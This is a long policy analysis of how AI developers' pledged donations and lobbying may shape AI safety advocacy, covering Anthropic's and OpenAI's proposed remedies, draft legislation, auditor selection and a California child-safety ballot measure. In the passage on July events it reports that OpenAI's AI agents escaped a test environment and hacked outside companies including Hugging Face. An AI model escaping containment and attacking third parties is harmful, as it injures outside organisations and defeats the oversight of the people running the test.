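In October Anthropic announced a second source, the Public Benefit Fund, which would receive 5 percent of the company's shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports Anthropic as saying that the fund, the co-founders' pledge and a programme that matches employees' donations would together dedicate about 20 percent of its shares to public purposes. The fund and the pledge account for about 15 percent, which leaves about 5 percent for employees' gifts and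 the company's matching.

| Source of money | Approximate share of Anthropic | Rough value at $1.5 trillion | Who decides where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | 10% | $150bn | Each co-founder |
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% | $75bn | Anthropic, under rules it had yet to publish in October |
| Employees' gifts and matching | 5% | $75bn | Probably the employees, within the programme's rules |

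So far these are only promises. The fund still needed stockholders' approval when Anthropic announced it. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the announcement "reflects more of an intention" than an act, according to Boston 25 News. The co-founders could also change their minds, and the shares could lose value. Some employees already have cash, because in February Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares.

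Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company's shares to the fund for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline, which Anthropic had not disclosed as of October. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the board could make the first addition when the company's value reached $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic plans to set up the fund as a wholly owned limited liability company. Unlike a US private foundation, such a company does not have to give away about 5 percent of its assets each year, and it has to disclose less. This gives Anthropic more discretion over its gifts and may make it harder for outsiders to see which groups depend on them.

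Anthropic says the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving in the United States or abroad. That would rule out gifts to a super PAC, but perhaps not policy research or public education. US tax law generally does not treat either as lobbying, though both can make a remedy more prominent. The exclusion covers only the fund, so Anthropic could give another $20 million to Public First Action from its ordinary budget, and the co-founders and employees could give to any campaign.

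OpenAI's charitable money would come through the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for protecting society from the risks of AI. The foundation made a more immediate commitment of $1 billion in 2026, according to Boston 25 News. Because the foundation controls OpenAI and owns part of it, its grants to safety groups would be industry funding, even though OpenAI itself refuses to fund 501(c)(4)s.

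Most of this money may never go to AI policy. Daniela Amodei has talked about funding disease research, and many donors in effective altruism prefer funding malaria nets to funding politics. But the sums are so large that a tiny fraction could transform AI advocacy. A thousandth of the co-founders' pledge would be about $150 million, more than the $112 million that Public First Action and Guardrails Alliance had raised by October.

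Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might review the company's safety claims. Advocates have reason not to count on such money, because when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid fraud in 2022, its charitable fund left groups without grants they had expected. A repeat is unlikely because Anthropic's wealth comes from a business with real revenue, but a fall in its share price could still reduce donations.

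Other donors are already responding to the donations they expect from AI developers' employees. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, reasoned that if Anthropic's staff would soon give large sums to his favourite charities, his own donations would do more good now than later. If other donors agree, groups could receive more independent money in the short run and less once the developers' employees start to give.

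## Which AI remedies developers and advocacy groups ask for

Developers' money can narrow what AI safety groups ask for only if the groups and the developers want different remedies. Anthropic, OpenAI and many of their critics now agree that developers should publish safety plans and let outsiders test their models. They disagree about who should choose the testers, how easily a government could stop a dangerous model, and whether anyone should build AI that far surpasses human abilities.

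### Ten remedies, from lightest to heaviest

The main remedies are listed here roughly in order of how much they would restrict a developer.

1. Voluntary commitments are promises that no law enforces. Anthropic publishes a page on how it meets its own, which include a policy from 2023 on adding safeguards as its models become more capable.
2. Published safety plans explain how a developer tests for serious risks and reduces them. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires them.
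3. Whistleblower protection forbids a developer to punish staff who report dangers.
4. Outside audits let independent experts test a developer's models and check its claims.
5. Legal liability makes a developer pay for harm its models cause, usually when it has been careless.
6. Blocking power lets a government stop a release or withdraw a model already in use.
7. Licensing requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. With blocking power, a release goes ahead unless officials act. With a licence, it waits until they do.
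8. Limits on computing power cap the chips or calculations that developers may use for training. Export controls restrict only foreign developers.
9. An internationally agreed slowdown would restrict how fast developers in several countries improve their models, so that none gains by racing ahead.
10. A halt would stop work on the most powerful AI. Some groups want to stop only superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

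The order is approximate, because a cap on computing power would cost a developer nothing if it were set above what the developer plans to use, while liability for a single catastrophe could bankrupt it.

Nearly all of these remedies bind developers, but developers also support some measures that would mainly burden others. OpenAI endorsed California's AB 1864, which requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, which would reduce chipmakers' sales and hold back Chinese rivals. Tobacco companies similarly supported furniture rules that cost them nothing, and those rules worked badly, but screening DNA orders could still be a useful precaution.

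### Who supports which remedy

Anthropic (2026) set out its demands in its Advanced AI Framework in June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added to them in later essays. The main statement of OpenAI's demands is *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by its global affairs chief, Lehane (2026). In the table, "silent" means Lehane does not mention the remedy in that piece.

| Remedy | Anthropic | OpenAI |
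|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Supports, but wants laws too | Supports, but wants laws too |
| Published safety plans | Supports, with penalties for breaches | Supports the laws in California, New York and Illinois |
| Whistleblower protection | Supports | Silent, though it supports SB 53, which includes it |
| Outside audits | Supports | Supports |
| Legal liability | Would keep existing liability | Silent |
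| Power to block a release | Supports, with limits | Wants shared rules on when to stop, but names no agency to enforce them |
| Licensing | Suggests licences for auditors, not developers | Silent |
| Limits on computing power | Supports limits on China's access to chips | Silent |
| Internationally agreed slowdown | Supports working towards one | Supports international standards on when to slow or stop |
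| Halt | Opposes | Would stop its own work if it could not make it safe |

Both companies want these rules to cover only the largest developers. Anthropic's framework applies to a company that uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules would therefore not raise small rivals' costs, as large companies would want if they were using regulation against start-ups. They would also exempt a start-up that spent $900 million on research and built a dangerous model before it had many customers. Anthropic suggests later adding a test based on capabilities.

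Other organisations range from opponents of strict rules to supporters of a halt.

| Organisation | Position |
|---|---|
| Google | Signed the voluntary White House accord; opposed SB 1047, a stricter California safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 |
| Meta | Signed the accord; also opposed SB 1047 |
| Leading the Future | Wants one national framework and opposes strict state laws |
| Public First Action | Wants transparency from developers and other safeguards |
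| Future of Life Institute | Wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| ControlAI | Wants a ban on superintelligence |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Wants an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence |
| PauseAI | Wants an international pause in training the most powerful general systems |

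The last four are not known to take money from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, but some of their funding has ties to the industry. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, eight years before he founded the AI developer xAI. MIRI has received large grants from Coefficient Giving, whose main funder invested in Anthropic.

A ban on superintelligence has support outside these groups. AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's statement. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

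### How the developers' positions changed

In June 2025 Amodei asked for much less, a national transparency standard under which developers would publish how they test their most powerful models (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). A year later, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* gave two reasons for this caution. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. And few policymakers would have accepted anything stronger. Advocates can therefore settle on a light remedy because it looks achievable, without any donor encouraging them.

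In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to California Governor Gavin Newsom that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation without making AI safer (OpenAI, 2025).

Both companies asked for more in June 2026. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework based on the new state laws, with a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models. A week later, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and called for mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. His proposal is less strict than aircraft regulation, which requires official approval before a design enters service, because a company could release a model unless the government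 intervened.

When Anthropic announced its second gift to Public First Action in July, it repeated that transparency alone was not enough. By then it was asking for more than the transparency and general safeguards it had cited for the first gift.

That month OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier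 Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a pause. Endorsing work on developing these tools commits a company to much less than agreeing to slow down. But governments could hardly enforce a slowdown without a way to check whether developers were complying, so the request also helps people who want a stronger remedy.

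OpenAI then asked California to add rules to SB 53 requiring developers to notify any organisation whose security their models had breached, Fortune (2026) reported in August. On 9 September it called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four more California bills. One, SB 813, sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks. Another, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register and meet independence requirements. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not supported some of the four bills in the past, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. Newsom signed two of the four that week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

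OpenAI's statement included both requests for laws and a description of the company's own practice. The Next Web listed mandatory alignment tests before deployment among OpenAI's demands, but Lehane described such a test only as OpenAI's own practice before using its Astra model more widely inside the company. This is a much lighter remedy than a legal requirement because the company can drop it.

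In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September), Amodei (2026) proposed slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. His plan begins with evaluators who work inside each company with much the same access as employees. Democratic countries would then coordinate limits on the pace of development, and finally try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Altman said OpenAI would also admit such evaluators (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

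On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but argued that one company could endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

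### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the company confirmed it was circulating the draft. Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that was already before the House.

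Mowshowitz wrote in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that, compared with the FRONTIER Act, the draft had stronger transparency rules but weaker enforcement, and would override more state law. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's business interests had taken priority over safety.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less hostile. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said Anthropic had done more than other developers by proposing a bill at all. He agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, including on rulemaking and emergency powers to shut down a model, but thought it had better provisions on auditors' access to information.

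Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Some of Amodei's ideas were so new that the company had not yet worked out how to turn them into law. Anthropic soon said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined stronger legislation. The table compares Anthropic's three versions with OpenAI's September statement.

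| Question | Anthropic, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei, November | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would audit? | A qualified evaluator engaged by the developer, or eventually a government agency | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Government agencies or licensed third parties | Independent assessors who meet federal standards |
| Who could block a model? | A government agency, possibly only through a court | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, which could also block training | Nobody named |
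| Would federal law override state law? | Only if the federal law were very strong, and then narrowly | Yes, on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | States could go further in most areas | Not stated; states should act until Congress does |

### Who would choose the auditors

Under Anthropic's June framework, an evaluator would see the developer's full risk report and most capable models. It could publish its disagreements as long as it protected confidential information, and it could not have a financial interest in the developer.

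But the developer would normally choose the evaluator, and Anthropic itself warned that companies might look for the most lenient one. If nine of ten qualified evaluators would judge a model too dangerous to release, a developer free to choose could look for the tenth. If the government assigned evaluators at random, the developer would have only a one-in-ten chance of getting that evaluator. Anthropic suggested random assignment as an option, especially for high-stakes cases, along with a common fund to pay evaluators.

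The October draft would let developers pay evaluators directly, provided the payment did not depend on the findings (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*). A developer could still drop a strict evaluator the following year, just as a funder can decline to renew an advocacy group's grant. Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to prevent developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

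OpenAI wants Congress to set standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access, but Lehane does not say who would pick each company's assessor either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the obligations listed in OpenAI's June blueprint form a sequence in which some steps must come before others, although the blueprint does not spell out that order.

Evaluators who work inside a company may learn more than those who only visit. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises the idea of embedding evaluators but says developers have withheld the full access they promised in order to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade the rules. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own.

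### Who could stop a model

The June framework offers lawmakers several ways to block a model. An agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy more models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also lists possible limits on this power. One would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk if neither the developer nor its evaluator had found a significant danger and both had followed the required procedures. The government's ability to act would then depend largely on the choice of evaluator.

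The October draft set further conditions on halting a model, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt the model, but could not halt it alone. The judge could order a halt only if the model was likely to soon cause a disaster that killed or badly hurt more than 50 people or caused losses above $1 billion.

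Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the Hugging Face attack would not have met that threshold. The threshold also depends on how soon the harm is likely to happen, so a model with a small chance of killing thousands of people several years later might not qualify, even though the danger is serious.

The draft also allowed a halt for only three of the four risks in Anthropic's framework. It left out automated AI research, although a month before the leak Amodei had named AI's growing ability to build its own successors as his first reason for slowing down. But the draft was stronger than the June framework in one respect, because it let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, whereas the June remedies focused on deployment. Mowshowitz, otherwise a harsh critic, called this a big improvement.

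He would reverse the procedure, letting the government stop a dangerous model before the developer could challenge the decision. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. Anthropic has specific reasons to fear abuse, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026. In June the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Bullock acknowledged that someone who took safety seriously might still want weaker emergency powers if they did not trust the president to use them responsibly. But if a court can act only when harm is imminent, it may act too late.

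Hashim argued that the draft could make it legally harder to block a model, partly because it would bar other federal agencies from doing so. Cimino replied that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If courts agreed with him, the Commerce Department could probably still impose restrictions like those in June.

By November, Amodei was proposing that the government be able to block training as well as deployment when a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself planned to test a wait of only 14 days, but it had already delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

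OpenAI promises to slow or stop work on systems it cannot make safe, and wants governments to set shared rules for when all developers should do the same. It does not say who could enforce those rules against a developer that refused, which makes its proposal weaker than both Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act.

### State laws and liability

In June Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state law only if it passed a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the framework's best measures, and then only on narrow subjects such as testing and licensing evaluators. The October draft did not meet that standard. Its shutdown power was weaker than the June framework's, but it would still have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting.

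Cimino defended common national standards on those subjects and said some members of Congress would not support a bill that left state regulation untouched. The draft may therefore have been a compromise to win votes. He promised to make clearer that states could keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating developers' ability to shut models down. In November Amodei said that any federal law should mainly set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas.

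OpenAI now describes state laws as a route to national rules. Under this approach, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism", states would adopt similar safeguards and Congress would later write them into federal law. OpenAI is more favorable to state laws than it was in its 2025 letter, though it still wants them to converge. It does not say whether a state could keep a stricter rule once Congress had acted.

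Anthropic is clearer about liability. Amodei wants companies to remain responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they followed every safety rule. This would preserve an existing remedy without strengthening it. Lawsuits can also lead to much heavier remedies than damages. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI want a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards are in place.

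### Slowing down or stopping

Developers and advocacy groups disagree most about whether to halt work on superintelligence. Amodei's proposals would make AI development slower and more closely supervised, whereas the Future of Life Institute and MIRI want governments to prevent superintelligence until people know how to control it. A 90-day wait would delay each new generation of models but would not stop a company from eventually building superintelligence.

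Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits. He also believes that careful developers can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

His argument about authoritarian states is strong against a pause by the United States alone, but weaker against a verifiable international agreement that included China, which is closer to what MIRI and PauseAI want. He could reply that such an agreement is unrealistic, but his own plan also includes trying to negotiate with China. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, his disagreement with these groups is mainly about what governments can achieve. If he would not, the disagreement depends on his confidence that companies can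 build superintelligence safely, which is the claim these groups most dispute.

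## Whether developers' money would narrow the AI safety agenda

Developers now support stricter AI rules than they did in 2025, but Anthropic opposes a halt and neither it nor OpenAI has asked for developers to be licensed. If AI safety groups came to depend on money from developers, their executives and their employees, a smaller share of advocacy effort might go to measures that bind or slow developers. Selection, steering or both could cause this.

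By late 2026 Anthropic wanted compulsory audits and a government power to block training, so it has little reason to spend money opposing binding rules in general. The more plausible worry is that developers' money would make restrictive remedies they do not support less prominent: licences for developers, limits on computing power at home as well as in China, and a halt to work on superintelligence.

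### How a shared outlook could select groups

One writer in the effective altruism movement argued in March 2026 that funding could come to favor some AI safety work over other work without anyone planning it. Effective altruists who worried about AI joined AI companies, some of which became very valuable. Their employees can now give large sums to AI safety charities, including those that assess the companies. Donors and charities share friends, advisers and sources of information, so they tend to agree on which work looks useful. They would probably value tests that support Anthropic's safety policy and research that makes its models more reliable, but regard a campaign to stop the company's work as a mistake.

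Hiring strengthens this effect. People who think nobody should build superintelligence seldom apply to Anthropic, so few of its newly rich employees are likely to fund a halt. Those who do join spend years among colleagues who believe that careful companies should build powerful AI. They may come to agree because the arguments are good or because everyone around them agrees, and it is hard to tell which.

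Some of Anthropic's staff have expressed a preference for safety measures that companies can adopt without losing speed. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's revised safety policy, favours such measures. They may well be easier to achieve, but a donor who supported nothing else would reject any group that wants a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive has since called for a slowdown, so its employees' preferences may have changed too.

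Donors may also be slow to notice a mistake. They can find out whether malaria nets reduce child deaths, but they can't count the AI catastrophes that didn't happen, so they have to rely on experts, many of whom work for the companies or for groups that the donors themselves fund. If those experts underrate a remedy, the error could last for years.

The argument is less clear about when ordinary giving becomes a problem, since all donors fund what they believe in. Its author says giving becomes a problem when it weakens a group's ability to reach conclusions that threaten the donor, even if the group has no such conclusions to report. That could happen without the group ever changing what it asks for. The argument therefore describes a risk of steering, and other evidence would be needed to show that steering has occurred.

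### The accusations so far

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has publicly accused the grantmaker Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer's article includes a statement from Coefficient about its work with other donors, but no reply to her accusation.

Coefficient's ties to Anthropic make the accusation plausible, but its staff could also reject PauseAI US because they think a pause is unworkable or that public protest is a poor use of money. Coefficient's large grants to MIRI, which wants an international halt, would count against Elmore's accusation only if Coefficient made them after MIRI began campaigning for one. A better test would be to compare how Coefficient treated similar proposals before and after Anthropic's founding in 2021. If it had always turned them down, its ties to Anthropic would be an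 unlikely explanation.

In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy", according to Gold. Sacks's complaint that Anthropic promotes too many rules is very different from Elmore's view that Anthropic's allies hold back strict remedies.

Sacks and Anthropic could both be partly right if Anthropic's money supported rules it could easily follow at the expense of stricter ones. Anthropic already publishes safety plans and tests its models, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost a rival that did neither. Its proposed rules exempt smaller companies but could still burden large rivals such as Meta. Sacks also had a political stake in the dispute, because the administration he served wanted to stop states from passing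 their own AI laws.

### Reasons to expect less narrowing

Donors at AI companies may sincerely fear AI. Some joined Anthropic for that reason and might support rules that reduced the value of their shares. But even sincere donors could leave some remedies unfunded. Dario Amodei evidently takes the danger seriously and still calls a pause undesirable, so someone who shared his views could give generously to AI safety and nothing to PauseAI.

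Employees do not always back the same candidates as their leaders. OpenAI staff gave money to Alex Bores while the company's president helped fund the campaign against him. There is less evidence that Anthropic's employees act independently, since Pho and Waldron describe its workers and executives as "walking in lockstep". Bores was campaigning for state safety laws, which Anthropic supported, so these donations do not show that employees at either company would fund advocacy for a halt.

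Rival donors can widen the debate, as insurers did when they promoted airbags that carmakers opposed. Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future fund opposing campaigns, but neither side is known to fund advocacy for a halt to AI development, so support for that remedy has to come from other donors.

Developers' positions can also change quickly. A group that took Anthropic's money in 2025 and followed its donor's position from then on would have ended up demanding much more than transparency. But the company may not keep moving in this direction, especially now that it has public shareholders.

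### When new money cuts spending on a remedy

Campaigns for restrictive remedies could keep all their current funding even if developers and their employees give them almost nothing. Suppose groups that campaign on AI rules spend $200m a year, $40m of it on restrictive remedies. Developers and their employees then add $300m a year and give 5 percent of it to these remedies. These figures are assumptions, although $300m would be only about 0.2 percent of the Anthropic co-founders' pledge if the company were worth $1.5 trillion.

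The new share of restrictive remedies is

S = (s × T + h × M − L) ÷ (T + M)

where T is the original spending, s is the original share, M is the new money and h is the fraction of the new money that goes to restrictive remedies. L is the amount that groups switch from restrictive remedies to lighter ones. If no group switches, L is zero and

S = (0.20 × $200m + 0.05 × $300m) ÷ $500m = 11 percent.

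Spending on restrictive remedies has risen from $40m to $55m, but their share of all spending has nearly halved. If no group switches, their share falls whenever the fraction of new money that goes to them (h) is smaller than their earlier share (s). The amount spent on them falls only if the loss of existing spending on them (L) is greater than the new money they receive (h × M), which is $15m here. The table shows several ways groups and earlier donors might respond.

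| Assumed response | Spending on restrictive remedies | Total spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new money | $40m | $200m | 20% |
| New money, with no other change | $55m | $500m | 11% |
| Groups switch $10m to lighter remedies | $45m | $500m | 9% |
| Groups switch $25m to lighter remedies | $30m | $500m | 6% |
| Earlier donors withdraw $25m from restrictive remedies | $30m | $475m | 6% |
| Earlier donors move $45m from lighter to restrictive remedies | $100m | $500m | 20% |

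In the third row, groups have dropped $10m of work to please donors, yet spending on restrictive remedies is still higher than before. A researcher who looked only at total spending would miss the donors' influence. The fifth row has nearly the same result as the fourth, although no group has changed its position. That could happen if donors outside the companies stopped giving because they thought AI safety no longer needed their money.

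Developers' money could also raise restrictive remedies' share of spending. If developers put 25 percent of the $300m into these remedies, spending on them would reach $115m, or 23 percent of the total. But nothing Anthropic or its leaders have said suggests they would give that much to campaigns for licences or a halt. If the new donors give on this scale, their choice of what to fund therefore seems likely to reduce the share, but actual spending on restrictive remedies would fall only if groups or earlier donors also changed their behaviour.

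### OpenAI and child safety in California

Nobody has traced an AI developer's grant to a change in what an AI safety group asks for. The closest case concerns chatbots and children in California, where OpenAI and a campaign group went from opponents to partners in about three months.

In 2025 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children's use of technology, co-sponsored a California bill on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. The bill would have barred companies from offering a child a companion chatbot that might foreseeably encourage harms such as suicide or disordered eating (CalMatters' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*). OpenAI's lobbyists and others opposed it (KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that October and signed a narrower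 law that relied on disclosure and usage warnings.

Common Sense then proposed a stronger version as a ballot initiative, which voters could pass without the governor's signature. In December OpenAI proposed a competing initiative that largely repeated the law Newsom had just signed. Local News Matters reported that each initiative included a clause under which the one with more votes would prevail. Critics called OpenAI's initiative a manipulative attempt to block stronger protections.

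On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced a single initiative, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the measure and welcomed OpenAI's "full support". The joint announcement did not mention money, but OpenAI would commit at least $10 million to the campaign, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*.

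California's Legislative Analyst, who estimates the cost of proposed initiatives, reviewed Common Sense's original proposal in *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025) and the merged version in *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026). The table compares the two.

| Subject | Common Sense's original | Merged with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots capable of specified harms | Banned for under-18s | Allowed, with safeguards |
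| Audit results | Public summaries of audit reports | A yearly public report on overall findings |
| State penalties | $25,000 per violation | Up to $1,000, or $10,000 for wilful violations or false information |
| Damages for a harmed child | $5,000 per violation up to $1m, or three times the actual damages if greater | None; only the state could enforce the measure |
| Smartphones in lessons | Banned | Not covered |

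If a company committed one violation against each of 100 children, the state could have sought $2.5 million under the original version, but at most $100,000 under the merged version, or $1 million if the violations were wilful. The original version would also have let the families sue, and their damages might have been far larger than the state's penalties.

The merged measure removed parts of the original, but it also required companies to estimate users' ages and offer parental controls, and it banned advertising aimed at children. None of these provisions appears in the official analysis of the original. But OpenAI was already adopting some of them. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) lists age prediction, parental controls and rules against romantic engagement with teenagers among the company's changes over the previous year. The merger kept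 or added remedies that would cost OpenAI relatively little and dropped some that could have cost it a great deal. Compulsory audits are a partial exception, since companies would have had to pay for them every year.

In a letter asking legislators to scrutinise the measure, eight people from child-safety and technology groups argued that its definition of severe harm covered physical injury but omitted mental distress (Bennett, Haworth and colleagues, 2026). They added that the measure appeared to block class actions under any law over harm to children from AI. Some of their other objections were weaker, such as the suggestion that an exemption for commercial systems might cover ChatGPT. The official analysis describes an exemption for business-only tools, and Common Sense named ChatGPT as a product the measure would cover.

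They also warned that later changes would need a supermajority in the Legislature and have to further the initiative's purposes. A weak remedy could therefore have made a stronger one harder to pass. John Bennett, one of the signatories, complained to KQED that Common Sense had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out groups it had been working with, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

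### Whether OpenAI's money changed the demand

After reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which would pay for the campaign, Common Sense dropped demands it had made only weeks earlier. OpenAI had opposed the group's original position, so it was not choosing to fund a group that already agreed with it. But this does not prove that the promised $10 million changed the group's position. Common Sense also had reason to fear an expensive contest, because OpenAI could have spent that money, or much more, promoting its own initiative. In 2020, ride-hailing and delivery companies spent $200 million on a successful California initiative that exempted them from a labour law.

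Common Sense might have compromised even without that threat. Newsom had already vetoed a conditional ban, and voters facing two similar initiatives might have rejected both. Common Sense's founder, Jim Steyer, presented the deal as a way to get most of what he wanted. The compromise is still best described as steering if expected spending by either side was a main reason for it, which seems likely. However, Common Sense risked losing an expensive campaign rather than a grant it depended on.

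OpenAI's role was much less visible in the campaign that followed. Three OpenAI lawyers formed a political committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, the day before the merger was announced. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From* (Zukas, 2026) summarises a San Francisco Standard investigation that found OpenAI was the coalition's only funder. In February the coalition's emails to child-safety groups called the initiative "sponsored by Common Sense" and named OpenAI only in small print on an attached flyer. By March the small print was gone, and the coalition's homepage did not mention OpenAI.

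Two of the coalition's 14 listed members resigned after learning who was funding it. A third said it first heard about OpenAI's role from the Standard's reporter. Fairplay, another children's group, had refused to join because of OpenAI. Coalition members and an OpenAI executive replied that they were fighting for the country's strictest law on AI and child safety, according to *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*.

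OpenAI said it did not fund outside political groups because it wanted to keep control of its spending. That reason did not apply to a committee that its own lawyers had created. The $10 million was a pledge, so it does not show how much OpenAI spent.

There is little sign that the coalition changed its members' views. Many children's groups would support age checks and advertising limits anyway. But hiding the funding deprived them of a reason to ask what the proposals left out. It could also have misled legislators, who might have taken the member list as a sign of independent support.

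### What California adopted

In March EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined other organisations in asking OpenAI to withdraw the merged initiative, partly because it would limit families' ability to sue. OpenAI shifted its effort to the Legislature. OpenAI was not the only large spender on the issue. A new conservative coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future, planned to spend at least $10 million that year on campaigns for child-safety rules and other AI safeguards (Gorge News Center's *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (2026)).

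At the end of August OpenAI endorsed SB 1119, a bill on companion chatbots, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. The law requires independent audits, as the merged initiative would have, and goes further in some respects. By default, children can use a companion chatbot for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). Only a parent can change those limits. The merged initiative would have let parents set time limits but did not impose any. A company must also assess the risks before it releases a new companion chatbot, not only once a year.

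OpenAI did not list the default time limits among the provisions it strongly supported. It said further study could "help improve key provisions", which may mean that it hoped to loosen some of them. But its endorsement set it apart from much of the industry. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

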